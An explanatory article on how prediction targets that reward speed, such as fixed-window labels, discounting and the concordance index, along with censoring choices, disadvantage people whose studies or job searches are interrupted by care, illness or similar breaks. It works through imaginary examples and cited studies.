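# How time-to-outcome objectives penalise people with interrupted life trajectories

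## What is a time-to-outcome objective, and whose lives are interrupted?

A time-to-outcome objective is a target, reward or evaluation metric that improves when an outcome comes sooner. Predictive models with such objectives estimate how soon a student will graduate, a jobseeker will find work, a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will leave hospital, and institutions use these estimates to decide whom to admit, lend to or help. A person's life is interrupted when, for a period, they cannot pursue the outcome or can pursue it only partly, for reasons such as caregiving, illness, disability, imprisonment or displacement. Calendar time includes these periods, so a model trained on it can score people with interrupted lives as less able or less reliable than they are.

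Ruth, an imaginary student, is on a four-year degree course. At the end of her second year, her father has a stroke. She takes a year out to care for him, then returns and finishes with the same marks as her classmates. Her college later wants to predict which applicants will do well, so it trains a model on past students' records to predict whether a student "finished within four years". Ruth's record has a 0 for this outcome, the same value given to a student who failed every examination and left in the spring of the first year.

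The quantity a model learns to predict or maximise is its target, also called the label when someone has recorded it for each person. The college's target is a fixed-window label, which records yes or no for whether the outcome happened within a set period. Any such measure depends on its starting point. Ruth took five years counting from enrolment, but two counting from her return. The measure also depends on whether it uses the elapsed clock, which counts all calendar time including interruptions, or the active clock, which counts only the time in which the person was able to pursue the outcome. The two clocks agree for most of Ruth's classmates but differ by a year for her. Somebody has to decide which interruptions to leave off the active clock, such as a year with a sick father but perhaps not a year of travelling.

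### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. It applies to loan defaults and lightbulb failures as well as to deaths (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022, *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*). An example with five imaginary students is enough to show its main ideas.

| Student | What happened | Elapsed clock (years) | Active clock (years) | Seen to finish? | Finished within four years? |
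|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Finished early | 3 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Bea | Finished on schedule | 4 | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| Ruth | Left for a year to give care | 5 | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Dev | Ill, studied half-time, still enrolled when the records end | 6 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Chen | Enrolled two years before the records end | 2 | 2 | No | Unknown |

Ruth had a pause, in which progress stops. Dev had a slowdown, in which progress continues more slowly, so each of his half-time years counts as half a year on the active clock in the table. If some of Ruth's course credits had expired while she was away, she would also have had a restart, in which earlier progress is partly lost.

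The college knows only that Dev needs more than six years and Chen more than two. Their records are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome occurred. Each person has a time *Y* to the outcome and a time *C* to the last record, in the notation of Sonabend and colleagues. The data contain only the smaller of the two, *T* = min(*Y*, *C*), and a marker for whether the outcome had occurred by then. Ruth's entry is 5 with a yes, and Dev's is 6 with a no.

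The survival function, *S*(*t*) = P(*Y* > *t*), is the probability that the outcome has still not happened by time *t*. Here, "surviving" means not yet having a degree. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which the outcome happens at a given moment among people for whom it has not yet happened. With time in whole years, the hazard is the number who finish in a year divided by the number who have not yet finished and are still under observation. Each year's survival is the previous year's multiplied by 1 − *h*(*t*).

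Nobody finishes in the first two years, so *S*(2) = 1. Chen's record then stops, which leaves four students. One finishes in year 3, giving a hazard of 1/4 and *S*(3) = 0.75. One of the remaining three finishes in year 4, so *S*(4) = 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and one of the last two finishes in year 5, so *S*(5) = 0.25. This running product is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It includes Chen for as long as the college could observe him, then drops him without counting him as a failure. If the college had recorded him as not finishing, it would have put the share finishing within four years at 40% instead of 50%. The method assumes that when a person's record ends is unrelated to how long that person would have taken (if the two are related, the censoring is called informative) and that no competing event, such as death, has ruled out the outcome.

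During the year she spent at home, Ruth's own hazard of graduating was zero. Her ability had no bearing on it.

### Where speed enters a system

In the most visible case, a model estimates how many years each applicant will take to finish, and an admissions office ranks applicants with shorter estimates higher. If the training data count elapsed time, including interruptions, Ruth's record trains the model to predict five years for people like her.

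A fixed-window label records only whether the outcome happened within a set period, so it depends heavily on the length of that period. If the college extended its window from four years to five, Ruth's label would change from 0 to 1, though nothing about her would have changed. Sonabend and colleagues allow that a prediction for one fixed date can work well if the date coincides exactly with the moment of decision, but they add that it generally does not.

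An objective can also favour speed by discounting later rewards. Designers of systems that learn by trial and reward commonly do this, shrinking the reward for each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a degree after four years is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and the same degree after five years is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Ruth's degree is worth a tenth less than Bea's, so maximising the total reward tends to favour students like Bea.

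Finally, designers use a metric to choose between finished models. A common one in survival analysis is the concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs of people that a model ranks in the order their outcomes occurred. A pair is comparable if the records show whose outcome came first. The five students make ten pairs, of which six are comparable; Chen's four drop out because his record ends too early. Bea and Ruth have the same marks and needed the same amount of study. If a model gives them the same score but orders every other comparable pair correctly, it gets 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92, because a tie usually earns half a point. A rival that differs only in ranking Ruth below Bea gets a perfect 1. The designers pick the rival, and they may do so without ever having decided that they wanted speed.

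### How common interruptions are

Official statistics count interruptions only indirectly. Surveys mostly record who is out of work, caring for someone or on leave around the time of the interview, so they miss people whose interruption is already over.

Unpaid care kept 748 million people aged 15 and over outside the labour force in 2023, 708 million of them women, according to *The impact of care responsibilities on women’s labour force participation* (2024), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization. Care was the reason for 45% of the women outside the labour force, while men more often gave education or illness. The total includes people who never entered paid work or will never go back to it, as well as people in the middle of a break, so it is a better measure of how many people care keeps outside the labour force than of how many interruptions it causes.

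In Spain, 36.2% of women and 30.6% of men aged 18 to 74 were looking after a child, a grandchild or a dependent relative in 2025, according to the *Economically Active Population Survey (EAPS)* (2026) from INE, the national statistics office. The sexes differed more in how care affected their paid work. Three quarters of employed carers had changed nothing about their jobs, but 8.3% of the women had cut their working time as their main adjustment, against 0.8% of the men. Among people aged 18 to 54 who had raised a child, 6.8% of the women and 0.8% of the men had taken a leave of absence on top of birth leave. A model that marks people down for gaps and short hours would therefore penalise mostly women in Spain, whereas marking them down for giving care would affect both sexes fairly evenly.

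According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 31.7% of women with children work part-time, compared with 5.1% of men (Eunews, 2026). In Belgium, women made up 61% of the more than 100,000 people who took parental leave in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Mothers still take most parental leave in Belgium*. That share probably understates the difference in time away, because mothers were also more likely to take the leave full-time or half-time. EVE Programme's *Parenthood and careers* summarises a study of 134 countries by researchers at the London School of Economics and Princeton, which found that on average 24% of women leave the labour market in the year their first child is born and 15% have not returned ten years later. Some of the women who leave therefore do return, though often after a long break.

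Caring for adults adds to this. In the United States, 63 million people, nearly one adult in four, had given ongoing care within the past year to someone with a complex medical condition or a disability, according to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025). AARP campaigns for older Americans, and its definition includes many people who never stopped working. Roughly 60% of these carers are women (The 19th, 2025). The load will probably grow. *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025) cites a projection that informal care per person in Europe will be nearly 50% higher by 2050 than it was early in the century, as populations age and fertility falls.

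For illness and disability, the rates at which people move in and out of work are more informative than the employment totals. Disability News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026) reports that 53% of disabled people of working age in the UK had a job in April to June 2026, compared with 82.4% of non-disabled people. The British government's *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025) reports that between 2014 and 2024 an average of 10.1% of disabled workers moved out of work from one year to the next, compared with 4.6% of other workers. Among people without work, 7.6% of those who were disabled moved into it, compared with 28.3% of those who were not.

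These rates are annual hazards. If they held steady, 79% of disabled people out of work would still be out of work three years later, against 37% of non-disabled people out of work. The rates would not hold steady, and many of the people counted are not looking for a job, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly a difference in hazard becomes a difference in elapsed time. A model also cannot treat disability as a fixed trait and adjust for it once, because nearly a third of the people the survey classes as disabled one year are not classed as disabled the next. Employment status changes too. Lancaster University's *Employment prospects for disabled people in the UK have stalled since 2019* reports that 420,000 disabled people in the UK left work in 2024 and 420,000 entered it.

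Imprisonment is harder to count this way. INE's survey covers only people living in family homes, so it excludes prisoners, and a count of prisoners doesn't show how many degrees, jobs or repayments their sentences interrupted.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A target can put a group at a disadvantage even when a model predicts it accurately for everyone. This happens when the target is a proxy for something else and differs from it more for one group than for another. The best-known demonstration concerns money rather than time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs well for both races. At the median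 score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care, so they were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

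They then trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the label. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share rose to 21.0% with avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and to 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed far less in how well they identified costly or sick patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the learning method, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024) explains that the models judges use in bail decisions have a similar weakness, because they predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do.

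Elapsed time can be used as a proxy for ability, just as cost was used as a proxy for need in the hospital study. A temporal proxy is a measure of time, whether speed, recency or continuity, that stands in for what the institution cares about. Interruptions make the two diverge. The college's model may be right that students like Ruth tend not to finish within four years, but if the college wanted to know who would master the course, the model predicts the wrong outcome. Estimating the size of the resulting error requires evidence on time itself, because none of the labels in the hospital study measured a duration.

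## How does rewarding speed turn a gap into a lower score?

Ruth's five years were four of study and one at home, and the same sum describes anyone whose progress stops for a while. Let *T* be the time to the outcome on the elapsed clock, *A* the time on the active clock and *G* the gap, which is the time lost to interruptions before the outcome arrives. Then

*T* = *A* + *G*.

A fixed-window label is 1 if *T* is no longer than the window, *w*. Subtracting a gap of known length from both sides gives

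P(*T* ≤ *w*) = P(*A* ≤ *w* − *G*).

A person who is away for *G* months has a window *G* months shorter than everyone else's, no matter how fast they work when they are there.

### Two jobseekers and a seven-month window

Tom and Ines, two more imaginary people, register as unemployed on the same day. While searching, each has a hazard of finding a job of 0.25 a month, so each needs four months of searching on average. Time is continuous here, not counted in whole years, and the chance of still having no job after *t* months of searching is exp(−0.25*t*). Tom starts searching at once. Ines spends the first three months looking after her mother, who has just left hospital, and then searches exactly as Tom does.

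A training company accepts only applicants with at least a 0.7 chance of finding work within seven months. Suppose its model predicts each applicant's true chance exactly. Tom has seven months to search, so his score is 1 − exp(−1.75) = 0.83. Ines has four, so her score is 1 − exp(−1) = 0.63. The company accepts Tom and rejects Ines.

The length of the window decides how much this matters.

| Window (months) | Tom | Ines |
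|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The difference is greatest when the window is exactly as long as the gap. It then shrinks by 22% with each month added to the window and has almost disappeared by two years.

To score 0.83 in her four months, Ines would need a hazard of 0.44 a month, which is 75% higher than Tom's. Karl is free to search for all seven months but has a hazard of only one in seven, or 0.14 a month. He scores 0.63, the same as Ines, although she finds work 75% faster than he does once she is searching.

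Discounting has a different effect. Suppose a system values a job found after *t* months at exp(−0.05*t*), so that the value falls by about 5% a month. The expected value for Tom is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), which happens to be 0.83 again. For Ines, the three-month gap multiplies this by exp(−0.15), giving 0.72. The loss is 14% whatever her hazard, and extending the horizon doesn't reduce it, but it does depend on when the gap comes. If Ines had searched for four months before her mother fell ill, she would probably have had a job by then, and the expected value would have been 0.80. Timing makes no difference under the seven-month label, because Ines has four months to search wherever the gap falls inside the window.

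### Pauses, slowdowns and restarts

Ines stopped searching completely during the three months she cared for her mother. If she had continued at half her usual rate, she would have lost the equivalent of only a month and a half of searching. Her score would have been 1 − exp(−1.375) = 0.75, which is enough to get her onto the course.

A restart has no effect on a job search with a constant hazard, because after four months of unsuccessful searching Tom is no closer to a job than he was on the first day and has no progress to lose. Restarts matter when people reach an outcome in stages. For example, a professional licence might require two examinations, each of which candidates pass at a hazard of 0.5 a month. In this example, the seven-month window opens when a candidate has already passed the first examination.

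| Interruption in the first three months | Finding a job | Getting the licence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Slowdown to half the usual rate | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pause | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Restart | No progress to lose | 0.59 |

In the last row, the first pass expires while the candidate is away, so she has to pass both examinations in the remaining four months. The absence lowers her chance by 0.11, and the expiry rule, which the licensing body chose, lowers it by a further 0.27.

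Repeated restarts are much worse. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007) studied computer jobs that begin again from nothing after each failure. They proved that if job lengths have no upper limit, the chance of the total time exceeding a given length falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that length grows. Suppose a student's interruptions come at random, once a year on average, and each one wipes out all progress. A course that needs 12 months of study then takes 20.6 months on average, and one that needs 24 months takes 76.7, even if the absences themselves take no time. People rarely lose all their progress, so these figures describe an extreme case, but they suggest that expiring credits do the most damage on long courses.

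### How the penalty outlasts the gap

Two years later Ines is looking for work again. Her mother has recovered, so nothing keeps her from searching, and her true chance of finding a job within seven months is 0.83, the same as Tom's. But the model's only input is her record, which shows a break, a short spell in her last job and a qualification that is getting old. It therefore gives her roughly the success rate of past jobseekers with similar records.

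Suppose seven in ten of those people lost three months of the window to a new interruption, the other three lost none, and all of them had a hazard of 0.25 while searching. Their success rate was 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.69. Ines therefore scores 0.69 and misses the cut-off again, although this time she has no gap in the window. The model is well calibrated by the usual test, since 69% of people with records like hers did find work in time. But 0.69 is too low for the people who could search throughout the window, whose success rate was 0.83, and too high for those who were interrupted, whose rate was 0.63.

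The penalty can also affect people who have never taken a break. Someone whose last employer went bankrupt may have the same short tenure as a returning carer, and the model treats the two alike. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) reports that Austria's employment service designed a model with an input for care duties that applied only to women and lowered their predicted chance of finding work. The deduction would be the same for a mother with reliable childcare as for one without it.

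Designers have good reason to use people's histories, because they predict well. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023), in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, used records of every unemployment spell in Sweden from 1992 to 2016 to predict who would find a job within six months. When they added income, employment and benefit histories to basic characteristics such as education, age, sex and number of children, their model explained more than twice as much of the variation. Employment history was especially informative, even when it covered only a year or a few years. But a thin employment history can result from caring for someone, illness or difficulty getting hired, and a model can predict well without distinguishing between these causes.

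Mueller and Spinnewijn also examined whether being out of work makes people slower to find a job. In 2006, newly unemployed Swedes had a 70% chance of finding a job within six months, while those still unemployed at six months had a 55% chance over the next six. The chance could have fallen because each person's prospects worsened, or because people with better prospects had already found jobs. The second explanation, selection, accounted for at least 49% of the fall, and for as much as 84% once they allowed for differences between people that the records did not show. A long spell of unemployment is therefore largely a sign that a person's prospects were poorer from the start.

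That inference doesn't hold for someone like Ines. She left the labour market because her mother was ill, so her months away don't indicate how employers respond to her applications. A model that treats all time out of work the same will still apply to her the pattern it found among people who were slow to find jobs. The Swedish study followed unemployment spells, though, not care breaks, so it doesn't show how much a care break damages someone's later prospects.

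### Why deleting the gap variable is not enough

Removing the field that records career breaks does not solve the problem, since the labels stay the same. Past jobseekers who missed the window because they were away are still labelled 0, and the learning algorithm will link that 0 to whatever other information it has about them.

A scoring model usually has enough data to work out the gap, even though none of the inputs it needs records a break. Subtracting a person's age on leaving education and their years in work from their present age gives the number of years they have spent out of work. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes a simple proxy, a single feature linked to a protected characteristic such as sex, from a complex proxy, a set of features jointly linked to one. Age, age on leaving education and years in work form a complex proxy for a gap. *Underrepresentation, Label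 Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes merely removing protected characteristics as ineffective, because other features encode the same information.

In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a model of time to death. Their data covered 7,874 people aged 50 or over in one Minnesota county. They adapted the concordance index to compare pairs of one man and one woman. When sex was among the inputs, the model ranked 80% of pairs correctly if the man had died first but only 43% if the woman had. A health service using it to ration preventive care would therefore have tended to put women too far down the list. Removing sex from the inputs cut the difference from 37.8 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers then raised one blood measurement and lowered another for every woman in the data, so that the two measurements together revealed her sex. The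 difference in the model without sex rose to 31.0 points.

Deletion worked until the other inputs contained the same information. Wang and colleagues created that overlap by hand, so their result shows that deletion can fail, but not how often it does. With career gaps, the overlap occurs naturally because employment dates define a gap.

Even so, deleting the variable can be worthwhile. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, considered models that predict arrests when the real concern is crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions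 of crime. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the recorded label and the true outcome in opposite directions.

A gap can be a sign both of greater ability and of slower progress in future. If two researchers have equally good publication lists ten years after their doctorates, but one was away for two of those years, she did in eight years what her colleague did in ten. The gap therefore suggests that she is more able. If interruptions tend to recur, it also suggests that her next project will take longer by the calendar, and a model trained on speed would give her a lower score because of it. If the model had no information about the gap, either directly or through other variables, it would score the two researchers equally. That is closer to the truth but still gives her no credit for the lost years. Giving her that credit requires changing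 the target itself, for instance by measuring it in active time rather than calendar time.

### When a low score helps

So far a low score has lost Ines a place, but it could also win her one. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on political philosophy to set out three principles that institutions use to allocate scarce goods. Some institutions give priority to the people in greatest need, as most American homelessness services do. Others choose those who will be best off afterwards, as selective schools do when they admit pupils who are already gifted. Emergency medical triage favours the patients who will gain the most from treatment.

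Allocation by need follows the first of these principles, and allocation by merit follows the second. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) formalise allocation by need in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. In their model, a programme can serve only a fixed share of people and counts a success each time it reaches someone whose outcome is bad enough, such as a jobseeker who would otherwise be out of work for a long time. The best rule is to estimate each person's probability of such an outcome and serve people from the highest probability down until the places run out. A merit rule serves people from the lowest probability up. If only Tom and Ines are competing for a single place, Tom gets it under the merit rule and Ines gets it under the need rule.

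Zezulka and Genin use "doves" for officials who help the people at highest risk and "hawks" for those who write them off as hopeless cases. They simulated versions of both policies with records of 32,148 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Without the simulated policies, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. The dovish rule, modelled on practice in Flanders, filled training programmes in order of risk, starting with the highest. The more hawkish rule, modelled on the Austrian plan, gave priority to people at middling risk. When each person went to the programme that suited them best, both rules reduced long-term unemployment to 38.6%, so withholding help from the people at highest risk brought no overall benefit. The gap between women and men fell to 3.2 points under the Flemish rule and 3.4 under the Austrian one.

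In the simulation, forcing the risk scores to be more equal between the sexes widened the difference in long-term unemployment under the Flemish rule to 4.1 points, more than at the outset, because it understated women's risk and so moved some of them down the queue for training. The simulation assumes that the programmes would work as well under a new allocation as under the old one, and it is about sex, not interruptions. Still, it suggests that if carers do take longer to find work, correcting their scores upwards may hurt them in a queue for support, even though it helps them in a competition for jobs.

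Which error matters most also depends on how the prediction is used. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) argues that the most serious error is missing people in need when a programme hands out benefits, and raising false alarms when it is punitive. In a scheme that offered social services to people likely to face another misdemeanour charge, a false alarm mostly wasted the staff's effort, according to *Case Study* (2020). False alarms can do more harm in a college. A student wrongly flagged as at risk takes up an adviser's time that another student needed, and may suffer stigma, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) points out.

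A pessimistic score does not guarantee useful help either. American courts use the same prediction, that a defendant will miss a hearing, to justify keeping some people in jail and releasing others under supervision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervision has meant counsellors and social services in a pilot scheme in Queens, New York, and electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois. The paper distinguishes between targeting people by their risk if they get no help and targeting them by how much difference the help would make. Ines and Karl have the same risk, so a score based on elapsed time cannot show that they need different help. Paying for someone to look after Ines's mother would raise her chance from 0.63 to 0.83 but would do nothing for Karl, who needs something that makes his search more effective.

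### Is the model simply accurate?

A defender of the training company could reply that the model's prediction was correct, since Ines was less likely than Tom to have a job by the seventh month.

As with Ruth's college, the model is accurate about speed, not ability. To judge ability, the company would have to compare what Tom and Ines would each achieve with seven months to search. The model estimates P(*T* ≤ 7), but a company looking for capable people needs P(*A* ≤ 7), which is 0.83 for both.

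*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes the same mistake in medicine. A model trained on hospital records from the Pittsburgh area in the 1990s associated asthma with a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But doctors deciding who needed a bed wanted to know what the risk would be if everyone received the same treatment, and the model was dangerously wrong about that. Tal observes that better data tend to make this kind of bias more pronounced, because the effect that causes it is real. In the same way, more complete records would let the training company predict Ines's seven-month outcome more precisely, but the prediction would not measure her ability any better.

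The defender's better argument is that a break may also lower ability, because skills go out of date and contacts move on. Suppose the three months away had cut Ines's hazard from 0.25 to 0.22. Her seven-month score would then be 0.59, but it would have been 0.79 at the same reduced hazard if she had been free to search for all seven months. Of the 0.24 that separates her from Tom, 0.04 therefore comes from searching less effectively and 0.20 from the three months she could not search. The model is right about the total, but a company that cared only about ability would deduct just the 0.04 and admit her.

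That split requires a record of when each person was away, and many institutions keep none. Some also have a good reason to care about the total time. An employer who must have a replacement in the job by March needs to know who will be available by then. Whether that justifies passing over someone like Ines is a question about fairness, which no measure of accuracy can settle.

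## What goes wrong when an interruption is coded as missing data, dropout or failure?

Institutions that don't record the dates of absences still have to enter something when a person stops. Nadia, an imaginary trainee, takes a self-paced bookkeeping course that people are supposed to finish within twelve months. She leaves in month 5 because her son is ill, returns in month 11 and finishes in month 18. She has taken 18 months of elapsed time and 12 months of active time.

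Nine other people started with Nadia. Seven worked straight through and finished in months 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. The other two were away for the same six months as she was and finished in months 16 and 20. So 60% of the group finished within twelve months, and everyone finished within two years. The company that runs the course wants to estimate these two shares to predict how future trainees will do. Its estimates depend on how it codes the three absences.

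| Coding of the absences | Entry for Nadia | Finished within 12 months | Finished within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dates | Finished in month 18 | 60% | 100% |
| Failure at the window's end | 0 | 60% | No estimate |
| Censoring at month 5 | Unfinished when last seen in month 5 | 84% | 100% |
| Deletion | None | 86% | 100% |
| Competing event at month 5 | Left for good in month 5 | 60% | 70% |

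The failure label gives the right share at twelve months, but it gives Nadia, like Ruth, the same 0 as someone who gave up for good. Coding the absences as competing events also works for the first year, but not afterwards, because a competing event rules out the outcome permanently and the estimate can never rise above 70%. Deletion leaves only the people who never stopped. If most of the leavers were carers, the carers still in the data are those whose caring never interrupted their studies, and the model will overestimate the chances of the next carer who enrols.

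On the active clock, eight of the ten finished within twelve months, since the three who left needed 10, 12 and 14 months of study. Censoring gives a fairly close figure, 84%, because it ends a person's record when they stop and uses the people who carried on to estimate how long that person would have taken without stopping. The company could therefore defend censoring as a rough way to measure ability, but 84% is far too high as a forecast of how many people will actually finish within twelve calendar months.

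### People who come back

Coding a departure as dropout treats it as permanent. Some of the best evidence on whether departures are permanent comes from HIV clinics, which record visits over many years. In Mali, *Re-engagement in care of people living with HIV lost to follow-up* found that 46% of the people whom treatment programmes had listed as lost (1,675 of 3,650) returned within three years, most of them in the first year. In Zambia, *Longitudinal Care Cascade Outcomes Among People Eligible for Antiretroviral Therapy* found that only 30.2% of the patients who disappeared after starting treatment were still missing at the one-year mark.

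Researchers sometimes count people as lost even when they know those people came back. The Indonesian study *Are there differences in HIV retention in care* included 1,900 patients on treatment, of whom 177 had gaps of at least 180 days and later returned. The longest gap lasted more than four years. The analysis treated all 177 as lost, and they made up roughly a quarter of its reported losses.

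Patients leave and return for different reasons than students do, so these rates are weak evidence of how many trainees come back. But studies of students face the same problem of definition. The National Academies' *The Path to the Ph.D* (1996) points out that many American doctoral students take leave and some return years later, so no fixed point marks the end of an attempt at a doctorate. Researchers have to choose a cut-off, and the shorter it is, the more interruptions they count as dropouts. Scott and Kennedy's *Pitfalls in Pathways* (2005), a study of students on courses below bachelor's level, separated interruption from dropout. It treated degree, transfer and dropout as competing outcomes, and stopping out (leaving for a time) as a feature of enrolment that might affect which outcome came first.

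### Informative censoring

The 84% in the table is a Kaplan–Meier estimate. One trainee finishes in month 3 and another in month 4, so *S*(4) = 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8. Three records then stop, leaving five people under observation. One of them finishes in each of months 8, 9, 10 and 12, which gives

*S*(12) = 0.8 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.16.

The real share still unfinished at month 12 was 0.4. The error comes from month 5, when three people left and the calculation divided their weight among the five who stayed, so that each of the five counted as 1.6 people. This would cause no error if the leavers were going to finish at the same times as the stayers, but none of them could finish before month 16.

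Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of censoring. Censoring is random if it is unrelated to the time to the outcome. It is independent if it is unrelated to that time among people who share the same recorded characteristics, and dependent, or informative, if it is related to that time even among those people. Researchers generally cannot tell which kind they have from the records alone, because the outcomes they would need to check are missing.

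Statisticians usually try to make censoring independent by recording more about people, but this is of limited help with interruptions. Suppose the company had recorded who was caring for a sick relative. Carers who took a break would still finish later than carers who stayed, because the absence causes the delay. Censoring someone at the start of a long break is therefore almost bound to be informative on the elapsed clock, however good the other data are.

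The direction of the error depends on why people leave. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the example of cancer patients with advanced tumours, who tend both to relapse sooner and to drop out of a study sooner. Censoring them makes relapse look slower, whereas censoring Nadia makes completion look faster. An employment office could make both errors with a single code, because some jobseekers stop reporting when they find work and others when they have to look after someone. If the office records both as "no longer registered" and censors them, it underestimates how quickly the first group finds work and overestimates how quickly the second does. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) makes the same point about clinical trials, where reasons for dropping out often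 vary between groups, so the error for one group can be larger than the error for all participants combined.

*Retention in Care and Connection to Care among HIV-Infected Patients* traced a sample of patients who had stopped coming to an African HIV clinic. Of the 48 whom the researchers found and interviewed, 35 were already getting treatment, mostly at other clinics. If everyone lost to the clinic is assumed to have stopped treatment, 60.1% of its patients were still in care after three years. The estimate rose to 75.8% when the researchers used what they had learned from the sample, even though they assumed that patients they had only heard about from others were not in care.

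### Learning only from people who have finished

Many developers exclude people with interrupted trajectories without intending to. They train a model on completed cases because only those have a known duration, and this leaves out the slow finishers.

Leaving out students who have not finished removes the most people from recent cohorts. Suppose that 80 of every 100 students take four years over a degree and the other 20, who take time out, need five and a half. A cohort that enrolled ten years ago contributes all 100 students to the training data, with an average of 4.3 years. A cohort that enrolled five years ago contributes only the 80 who have finished, with an average of 4.0. Students seem to be finishing faster, though nothing has changed. If the college introduced a bursary for carers between the two cohorts, the bursary would appear to have shortened degrees whether or not it worked.

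Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the effect of dropping censored records by simulating 1,000 people with a true median time of 25 years. About 31% of the records were censored. Dropping them gave a median of 22.1 years, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which kept them, was 25.1. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was accurate here because censoring was random by design.

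The same mistake distorted early research on COVID-19. *Lessons learned* (Lucke, Hazard and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Wuhan that left out 613 of its 813 patients because they were still in hospital. Patients in moderate condition tend to stay longest, since the mildly ill go home and the sickest may die quickly, so leaving out current patients mostly removes moderate cases. Lucke and colleagues tested the effect on 2,675 patients from a national registry in Israel, of whom only 311 (12%) were still in hospital when the data ended. Among people aged 60 to 80 who were critically ill on admission, the estimated risk of dying within 30 days was 0.34 with the current patients included and 0.63 without them. The estimate nearly doubled because the omissions were concentrated among the people who took longest to recover.

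Checks for bias often have the same gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty*, note that existing fairness methods either drop people whose outcome is unknown or ignore that it is unknown. If a college compares graduation times for carers and non-carers but counts only graduates, it leaves out the carers who are still away.

### Time in which the outcome could not happen

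Analysts underestimate a hazard if they count time in which the event could not have happened as time at risk. Statisticians call such time immortal time because they first met it in studies of death. Alligon and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which researchers found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful ones. But winners had to live long enough to win, and the analysis counted the years before they won in their favour. A later study of the same data found no significant difference.

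People who take leave have a similar stretch of guaranteed time. Suppose that all jobseekers on a register have a 0.1 monthly hazard of finding work while searching, and that half of those still searching after five months take six months off to care for someone. After returning, they search for another ten months on average. If an analyst counts all the months since registration, the leave-takers average 5 + 6 + 10 = 21 months per job found, which gives a hazard of 0.048. The same calculation for everyone else gives 0.128. The leave-takers look far less employable, although all the jobseekers are equally good at finding work.

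Taking out the six months of leave raises the leave-takers' estimated hazard only to 0.067. The rest of the difference comes from the first five months. Anyone who found a job in that time did not become a leave-taker, so the leave-takers' early months necessarily contain no successes, and all the quick successes are counted in the other group. Counting each person as someone who has not taken leave until the day their leave begins corrects this, and both hazards are then 0.1.

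Late entry to observation, or left truncation, also makes outcomes look slow. It happens when an institution starts following people after their clock has started and so misses those who have already finished. If Ruth's college changed its software and transferred only students who were still enrolled, the new database would include people who had taken time out but omit the quick finishers from older cohorts. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42.4% of people had the event before observation began and were therefore missing. Ignoring this gave an estimated median of 31.3 years, compared with a true median of 25. Counting each person only from the date they entered observation gave an estimate of 24.4.

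If the training company registers Nadia as a new trainee when she returns, it makes the opposite error. She appears to finish in seven months, faster than most of the people who never left, and her first five months are recorded as a dropout under a different trainee number.

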